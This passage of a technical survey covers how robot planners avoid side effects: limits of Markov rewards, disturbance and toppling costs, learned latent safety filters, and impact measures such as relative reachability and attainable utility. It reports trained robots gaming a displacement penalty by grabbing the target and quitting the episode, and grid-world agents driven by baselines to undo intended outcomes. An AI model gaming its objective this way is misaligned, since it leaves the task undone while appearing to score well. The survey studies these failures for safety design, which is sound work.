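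A designer who needs only one acceptable plan can give opening A and shutting B the lowest step costs, but this works only if A can open. If A is stuck shut, the step cost at B still favours shutting B, so the robot leaves both windows closed. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a related reason for caring about the whole ranking. Robots can rarely find the best behaviour, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

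Such tasks also occur outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no Markov reward that could express them. Random tasks may not resemble household tasks, though, so the results don't show how often a robot designer would meet the problem.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar limit for attitudes to risk. Suppose one plan is certain to spill 5 ml of wine. Another has a 4% chance of a leak that spills 5 ml at each of 20 steps, 100 ml in all. The owner can wipe up 5 ml, but 100 ml would ruin the carpet, so the owner prefers the small, certain spill. If a 5 ml step costs c, that plan costs c and the risky one costs

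0.04 × 20c = 0.8c

on average. The planner chooses the risky plan whatever the value of c. Adding the running total to the state, as described earlier, solves this too. If the cost is the square of the total, the certain spill costs 25 and the risky plan costs 0.04 × 10,000 = 400.

With the cross-entropy method, a designer can also score a whole plan at once, so events within that plan need no extra state variable. The software still has to record events that happened before the plan began, such as opening window A.

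Some requirements concern what the robot could do rather than what it does. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks, and their main example is the instruction to remain able to return to the starting point. The robot need not go back, so the path it takes doesn't show whether it has complied. They prove that for any single known environment, an ordinary reward can rank behaviours correctly. But if the requirement really does depend on what the robot could do, no single ordinary reward works in all environments.

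Suppose a robot without a key steps outside and pulls the door shut. The door has an ordinary handle in one house and locks by itself in another. The robot's action and location are the same in both, so a fixed penalty for shutting the door is wrong in one of them. A record of the robot's history doesn't help, because it contains only what has happened. The designer could add the type of lock to the state, but would have to do the same for every other way the robot could get stuck.

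Skalse and Abate regard this as a serious drawback in reinforcement learning, where the aim is often to avoid relying on a known model. An MPC planner already has a model and can use it to check whether a way back exists, which is how reachability penalties work. This check is only as reliable as the model, and the training data for a world model trained on tabletop videos may not include a self-locking door.

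Enlarging the state doesn't help with rules about averages over many runs, such as "break something in at most 1% of runs, and otherwise be as fast as possible." No state variable can supply the breakage rate, because it can't be determined from a single run. Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum, which rules out exact rankings by a threshold or by the worst-scoring objective. A designer can still search for a weight that meets the 1% limit in practice, as in the Lagrangian methods described earlier.

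| Harm or rule | What the state would have to include | Can a sum of step costs then express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Burner switched on | Position of the knob, whether the power is on | Yes |
| Letter thrown away | Which sheet is the letter | Yes |
| Salad contaminated | What the gripper has touched | Yes |
| Power bank on the cooktop | Where it rests | Yes, by charging for the risky placement |
| Second tablet | Tablets given today | Yes |
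| Egg broken without permission | What the owner asked for | Yes |
| Large spill | Total spilled so far | Yes |
| No way back | Everything that determines what the robot can still reach | Only where the designer or the model has covered it |
| Breakage limit over many runs | Nothing in a single run is enough | No |

In most rows, the obstacle is getting the information, not the summing of step costs. A longer or more precise record of the arm's own movements would not provide any of that information. For example, adding the total torque used so far to the state would not help with the letter.

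### What generic penalties still offer

The best argument for generic penalties is that the information in the table takes so much work to collect. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing every possible disruption explicitly requires a lot of human input and is unlikely to scale to varied environments. In the simulator of Balaji and colleagues, for example, users have to annotate objects, or even parts of objects, with parameters for how much force, heat and liquid they tolerate. Balaji and colleagues expect that language models could automate much of this, but a new ornament on a real shelf would still have no label.

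A force penalty works without identifying the object. If the cameras miss a glass door and the arm bumps into it, an object-level cost adds nothing because the door isn't in the planner's model. A speed limit still softens the impact, and a limit on measured force still stops the arm from pushing harder. The penalty also keeps working when the robot misidentifies a vase as a bottle. An object-level cost is most likely to fail on objects that nobody anticipated, and a generic penalty at least limits how hard the robot hits them.

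Hard contact also seems to be a common way for today's robots to do damage. Balaji and colleagues tested GR00T, a general-purpose robot policy from NVIDIA, on simulated kitchen tasks. It opened a cabinet door in 92% of attempts, but only 32% of attempts succeeded without damage. For turning on a microwave the figures were 92% and 12%, and for turning on a stove 88% and 8%. The simulator used for these three tasks models only mechanical damage, so all of the recorded damage came from excessive contact loads. The results don't show what share of all household damage is mechanical, because the recorded damage can include harm to the robot itself and leaves out harms such as a contaminated salad or a lost letter. The researchers also didn't test a generic force penalty, but in these failures the harmful plan has the higher force, so a larger weight on force would push the planner toward less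 harmful plans.

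## Adding costs for moved, toppled and irrecoverable objects

A cost on toppling can protect the half-newton glass without stopping the robot from opening drawers, but the planner then has to predict what happens to the glass.

### A cost function for reaching into a shelf

Agboh and Dogar (2021), in *Robust Physics-Based Manipulation by Interleaving Open and Closed-Loop Execution*, combined generic and object-level costs in a planner for an arm that reaches for a can behind other things on a shelf. The arm can hardly get there without pushing something aside, so a ban on contact would rule out the task. The planner simulates each candidate plan in MuJoCo, a physics engine, which predicts the position and velocity of every object. A plan has five steps of 0.2 seconds, and each step costs

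L = v_a c_a + v_d c_d + v_c c_c + v_y c_y

where each v is a weight and the four terms are:

- Acceleration: c_a = ‖u_t − u_{t−1}‖², where u_t is the list of commanded joint velocities.
- Disturbance: c_d = Σ_i ‖x^i_{t+1} − x^i_t‖², where x^i is the state of movable object i.
- Collision: c_c = 1 if the robot touches something fixed, such as the shelf, and 0 otherwise.
- Toppling: c_y = the number of toppled objects.

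The terminal cost is the squared distance from the gripper to the can, plus a weighted penalty if the gripper points away from it.

The text version of the parameter table lists six weight names but only five values. The gap probably affects only the last two names, which belong to the terminal cost. If so, the running-cost weights are 0.001 for acceleration, 1,000 for disturbance, and 200 each for collision and toppling. These numbers make disturbance look five times as important as toppling, but the terms have different units. With distances in metres, the contributions are:

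| Event in one step | Raw term | Contribution to the cost |
|---|---|---|
| One joint changes speed by 1 rad/s | 1 | 0.001 |
| All seven commands reverse at full speed | 276 | 0.28 |
| An object slides 2 cm | 0.0004 | 0.4 |
| An object slides 20 cm | 0.04 | 40 |
| The robot touches the shelf | 1 | 200 |
| One object has toppled | 1 | 200 |

Toppling an object adds as much cost as sliding it about 45 cm in a single step. The acceleration term has little effect except on the choice between plans that don't disturb the objects.

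The planner treats a plan as feasible only if its total cost is below 50, so one toppled object makes a plan infeasible. The toppling penalty therefore acts much like a hard limit. However, if the search runs out of rounds before it finds a feasible plan, the algorithm returns the lowest-cost plan it has found. And because the formula counts toppled objects at every step, an object that is already on its side adds 200 per step to every later plan. No plan can then be feasible until someone stands the object up again, although the planner can still rank plans by cost.

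### Slow pushes at a discount

According to the text of the paper, the disturbance cost penalizes moving objects from their initial positions and velocities. The equation charges for the change from one step to the next, which is a different quantity. The table compares the two for an object that slides 0.2 m, either in one step followed by nine steps at rest or evenly over ten steps. It ignores velocities and adds an unsquared charge for comparison:

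| Charge at each step | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Distance moved in the step | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Squared distance moved in the step (the equation) | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Squared distance from the initial position (the text) | 0.4 | 0.154 |

Under the equation, the slow push costs a tenth as much as the fast one, or 4 instead of 40 after weighting. Some reduction may be sensible, since a slow push is less likely to knock an object over. But both pushes leave the object equally far from its place, and a robot that pushed slowly enough could move everything on the shelf at almost no cost. A designer who cares about the distance should leave out the square.

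The squared cost works well for falls. An object that drops off the shelf falls about 0.2 m in the first 0.2 seconds and another 0.59 m in the next 0.2 seconds, which adds roughly 38 and then 346 to the total cost. The planner needs no separate term for falling, as long as the fall happens within the one-second plan.

Agboh and Dogar tested five ways of executing plans in 20 real scenes, for a total of 100 runs. Their own method, which replans only during the uncertain parts of a motion, succeeded about as often as replanning after every action and cut execution time by 40%. Executing a whole plan without feedback had a success rate about 35% lower. All five methods used the same four running costs. Agboh and Dogar didn't remove any term to measure its contribution, and the results don't include how far the objects moved or how many toppled. The experiment therefore shows that a real robot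 can work with such a cost function, but not how much disturbance the object terms prevent.

The added costs cover a toppled glass regardless of the force that topples it, but the planner has to know the position, shape, mass and friction of every object. In the tests, a motion-capture system, which a kitchen wouldn't have, supplied the positions. Friction is even harder to determine. The researchers allowed for coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4, and the glass in the earlier example tips instead of sliding once friction exceeds 0.25, so the simulator could predict a harmless slide where the real glass would fall. Several failures came from errors of this kind, when an object didn't move as planned and ended up in the gripper in place of the can.

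Even with perfect predictions, the cost is the same for a paper cup and a crystal vase. It also has no term for a spill from an upright cup or for an object that cracks without toppling.

### Household robots that learn to leave things in place

Ni and colleagues measured what the shelf experiment left out. Their simulated robot drives around a kitchen, picks up an object with its arm and carries it to a target position. At each step they added this penalty to its reward:

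λ(d_{t−1} − d_t)

where d_t is the total distance of all other objects from their initial positions and λ is 15. As explained earlier, these charges cancel along the way, so apart from discounting, only the final displacement counts.

The robot learned a policy through reinforcement learning from 45 million simulated frames, rather than planning with a model as in MPC. It acts on depth images without access to the objects' true positions, which the simulator used only to calculate the penalty.

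The researchers trained the robot in two stages, with no penalty for the first 20 million frames and the penalty for the remaining 25 million. They tested it in kitchens it hadn't seen, with objects it hadn't handled. A run counted as free of disturbance if the total displacement at the end was below about 1 cm. Each row is an average over five training runs:

| Training | Success | Success without disturbance |
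|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82.7% | 35.5% |
| Penalty in the second stage | 80.1% | 46.5% |
| Penalty from the start | 18.0% | 10.5% |
| Adaptive weight, starting at 1 | 30.8% | 15.2% |
| Adaptive weight, starting at 15 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Two-stage training raised the share of successful runs that disturbed nothing from about 43% to 58% and lowered the success rate by 2.6 percentage points. Because the training budget was equal and the success rate stayed almost the same, this is the best evidence here that a displacement penalty reduces displacement, though more than four in ten successful runs still disturbed something.

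Robots that received the penalty from the start mostly learned to give up. In the failed training runs, including some with extra prediction tasks, the robots picked up their target in 94.1% of episodes and then ended the episode about seven steps later. That earned them the reward for the pick-up and avoided the risk of knocking anything over on the way to the goal. Robots can still learn the task with the penalty, but not reliably. The middle three of the five runs averaged only 4.8% success, so given the overall average, one run must have reached at least 70%.

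The poor results for the adaptive weight come from the Lagrangian method described earlier, and they may be weak evidence of how well the method works in general. Ni and colleagues set the permitted disturbance to zero, and the measured disturbance can't be negative, so the weight could rise during training but never fall.

Robots also need to see what they might hit. When the researchers let the robot tilt its camera and rotate its arm, the rate of success without disturbance rose from 26.2% to 29.7% in the validation kitchens. The trained robots almost always began by looking down.

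In about 5% of test episodes, the robots moved something out of the way and later put it back. The penalty permits this because it counts only lasting displacement. For the same reason, it doesn't count a vase that wobbles and settles. The penalty also depends only on objects' positions. If the glass from the earlier example topples without rolling, its centre moves about 9.5 cm, so the penalty is the same as for sliding a chair 9.5 cm. An MPC planner with the same penalty would have to predict the final position of every object in the room, including those the camera can't see.

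The 2026 *RoboPRO* tests described earlier showed that learned policies still have this problem. Other researchers have since tried keeping the safety rule separate from the task reward, so that no gain on the task can outweigh it.

### Limits learned from examples of accidents

It is hard to write a formula for a spill, because the planner would have to track every drop. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used labelled pictures instead. Their latent safety filter has three learned parts:

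1. A world model predicts the encoding that follows each action. On the real robot this was DINO-WM, the model behind one of the goal-image planners described earlier.
2. A classifier ℓ(z) gives a negative number for encodings of failures, such as sweets on the table, and a positive number for everything else.
3. A value function V(z) estimates the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will encounter from now on if it does its best to avoid failure.

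Leaving out a discount factor that helps with training, the value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max_a V(z′)}

where z′ is the encoding that follows action a.

Suppose a glass has four possible states, with invented values of ℓ: upright (1), leaning (0.6), past its balance point (0.2) and on its side (−1). The classifier accepts the third state because the glass hasn't fallen yet. But the glass will fall whatever the robot does next, so V = min{0.2, −1} = −1. The robot can still let a leaning glass settle back upright, so V = min{0.6, 1} = 0.6 for the second state.

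Before each action, the filter predicts the next encoding. If that encoding's V is above a small threshold, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, a second learned policy takes over and steers the robot away from failure. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot can tilt the glass but not push it past its balance point.

Faster progress can offset a fall in a sum of running costs, but not in this formula, which takes a minimum. The value function also covers events after the planning horizon, so it can account for the tipped bottle wetting the laptop, provided the world model can predict that. An MPC designer could use V to check the first action of each plan, or require V to stay above the threshold at the plan's last state.

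### How well the filter works and how much data it needs

In a simulated test, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. The unfiltered policy already had a penalty for toppling in its reward, and the researchers had tried different weights for it. The comparison also includes SQRL, a filter that estimates the probability of a violation:

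| Method (50 runs each) | Success without toppling | Toppled a block | Didn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, looser threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, stricter threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter reduced toppling without making the robot stop, unlike the stricter version of SQRL. But the drop from 18 runs to 10 is small enough that it could be due to chance.

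The results on a real arm were clearer. The arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles, and one policy had learned to do this badly from demonstrations with a bag that the researchers had sealed on the inside. Without the filter, it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, losing a single sweet in three of them and 24% of the bag in the fourth. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter wasn't interfering with it.

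This protection needed 1,300 recorded sequences: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of spilling it. People labelled the images by hand. Breaking 150 wineglasses would cost much more than spilling sweets 150 times, so a designer would probably want to collect breakages in simulation. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) used simulation to collect failures for a pouring task, with about 3,000 sequences.

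The training data also determine where the filter works. It prevented spills from Skittles bags in new colours and on a black tablecloth, but failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and papery. The encoder may recognize any sweet bag, but the world model had only learned how one kind moves. Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. In a driving simulation, a filter whose world model was trained without right turns classified states as unsafe if avoiding a crash required turning right.

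The classifier gives one spilled sweet and a whole spilled bag the same label, failure. After the first sweet lands on the table, V should stay negative until someone cleans up, and the filter would keep overriding the robot. Nakamura and colleagues also have to recompute the value function for every new kind of failure. *AnySafe* (2025) addresses this by letting the user change the constraint while the robot is running.

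A user could also state the constraint in words. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) contains instructions for judging image sequences against a written rule. The robot violates the rule if it moves, tilts, topples, spills or breaks an object it should avoid, even indirectly through another object it is moving. That would cover the mug in the gripper touching the glass before the arm does. A written rule could presumably protect the letter on the desk too, if the camera and encoder can distinguish it from the scrap.

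### When the world model fails to predict the accident

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) points out that a world model can wrongly predict safe outcomes in unfamiliar situations, so a filter that relies on it may miss even known failures. Its proposed method, UNISafe, compares the predictions of several models and treats strong disagreement as unsafe.

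The models can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) therefore compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. If recent predictions have been off by up to a distance q, the filter searches all encodings within q of the new prediction and uses the lowest V it finds. With a threshold of 0.15, a prediction with a V of 0.5 looks safe, but the filter still intervenes if an encoding within q of it has a V of −0.2.

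The distance q starts at an upper limit, which the researchers set from the model's errors on separate recordings, so the filter is most cautious at the beginning. As the robot collects more errors, q becomes the smaller of that limit and the radius that covers a share 1 − α of the errors. The share α starts at 0.2. Every error larger than the radius lowers α by 0.04, which tends to widen the search, and every smaller error raises α by 0.01. These changes balance when one prediction in five falls outside the radius. The limit keeps the search close to encodings that the world model has learned, although the search can still include some that correspond to no real scene.

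The researchers tested the adaptive filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase, using 3,000 training sequences, of which 1,286 ended in failure. In one example, the original filter intervened only after the vase had passed its balance point, while the adaptive filter intervened in time. The adaptive filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the researchers disrupted the timing of the model or delayed its images, UNISafe had fewer failures than the adaptive filter, but its robot often stalled. The adaptive filter also left more tasks unfinished in those conditions, partly because the task policy had never learned to resume after an interruption. An MPC planner can replan from the new state, but unless its own cost includes V, it may keep proposing the motion that the filter has just blocked.

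In 480 runs, a real robot arm tried to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the images were two-thirds of a second old, the adaptive filter rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the other filters. Cao and Bansal note that their method only reacts to errors and offers no formal guarantee. If the model has been accurate until the arm reaches the vase, the filter won't have widened its search.

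Another weakness is that the encoding may leave out the object at risk. The robot's joint sensors measure its own position, but an obstacle appears only in the camera image. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares filters that use the planner's encoding, an encoding trained with safety labels, and a separate encoding made for safety. At one calibration setting, the filter with the separate encoding blocked about half as many safe actions as the other two, and its encoding included the obstacle. A designer who adds a filter to a goal-image planner may therefore need a second encoder.

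### Charging for lost options

All the methods so far require someone to decide what counts as harm, by writing a term or labelling failures. Krakovna and colleagues tried to avoid this with a general penalty on making things impossible. Their relative reachability measure starts from

R(x; y) = γ^N

where N is the smallest number of steps in which the robot can get from state x to state y, and γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. (This is the version for a world without randomness.) If the robot can't get there at all, R is zero. At every step, the robot pays a weight times

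d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max{R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0}

where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states. The measure is the average loss of reachability. It ignores gains, so new options don't make up for lost ones.

For example, a cup can be on the left of a table, on the right, or broken. The robot can move it or break it in one step but can't repair it. The baseline is the cup on the left. If the robot moves it to the right, the left position is now one step away instead of zero, and the penalty is (1 − 0.99)/3, or about 0.003. If the robot breaks the cup, it can no longer reach either intact state, and the penalty is (1 + 0.99)/3, or about 0.66, even though nobody told the robot that breaking cups is bad.

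A simpler measure, unreachability, measures only how hard it is to return to the baseline. It gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability does better, but it still penalizes repeated damage too little. With several such cups and no discounting, breaking the first removes two-thirds of all possible arrangements. Breaking the second removes two-thirds of what remains, or 2/9 of the total, and breaking the third removes another 2/27. A robot that has broken two cups therefore incurs little further penalty for breaking the rest.

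Attainable utility, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in 2019, replaces states with goals:

d(s; s′) = (1/|𝓡|) Σ_r |V_r(s′) − V_r(s)|

Here 𝓡 is a set of reward functions, and V_r(s) is the most reward that the robot could collect from state s if r were its goal. If 𝓡 has one reward function per cup, and each gives reward as long as its cup is intact, every broken cup adds the same penalty. The absolute value penalizes gains as well as losses, so unlocking a useful cupboard could add a penalty.

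### What to compare with

The choice of baseline state matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid worlds, and each gave the robot an incentive to make a different mistake.

- In the sushi world, a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry diner. If the baseline is the starting state, the eaten dish is a loss, so the robot takes the sushi off the belt.
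- In the vase world, the robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the robot never acted, the vase should be broken by now. The robot collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt.
- The box world, described earlier, tempts the robot to trap a box in a corner.

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have followed if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The robot then pays for each effect once, when it causes it. To include delayed effects, the calculation also simulates what would happen if the robot did nothing afterwards. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability:

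| Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Never acting | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Skipping the latest action | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Attainable utility also passed all three tests with the stepwise baseline, while unreachability failed the box test with every baseline. These results are averages over 20 runs, with the weight tuned separately for each world. They show that the measures can work, but each world was built to isolate one mistake.

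Doing nothing is hard to define for a real arm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in it adds no penalty. They define inaction as being switched off, but a gripper that opens when it loses power would drop the glass it is holding. The baseline would then include a broken glass, and the robot could smash the glass without penalty. Holding still would be a better default, but it isn't always harmless either. If a robot turns on a tap to fill a pan, holding still in the baseline means never turning the tap off, so the method penalizes the robot for the flood.

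### Computing lost options on a robot

Krakovna and colleagues state that the exact measure isn't tractable beyond grid worlds. It needs the reachability of every state from every other. Ten objects with 100 possible positions each already have 10²⁰ arrangements, and therefore 10⁴⁰ pairs of arrangements. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead.

A designer might choose ten target states, each with one object back in its original place. But checking whether the robot could put an object back is a separate planning problem each time. With 300 candidate plans of five steps, and a comparison with the baseline at each step, the planner would have to solve 300 × 5 × 10 × 2 = 30,000 such problems before each action.

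A network that estimates the number of steps between two states would be much faster, and some goal-image planners already use one as a terminal cost. It would also have to detect when one state can't be reached from another. Training data from successful demonstrations contain few broken glasses, so the network could easily estimate that a broken glass is 30 steps from being whole again. The grid-world experiments had the opposite bias because they treated every state as unreachable until the robot had found a way there. That rule would penalize a household robot for most unfamiliar but harmless changes.

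If a designer could compute them well enough, these measures would cover the box in the corner, the self-locking door and the spoon behind the cooker without a separate rule for each. They would still miss harm that doesn't reduce the robot's options, such as letting a cup of coffee go cold when the robot could replace it. They also penalise losing a scrap of paper as heavily as losing a letter. Krakovna and colleagues propose weighting states by how much people value them and learning those weights from human feedback, but this requires some of the labelling that the measure was meant to avoid.
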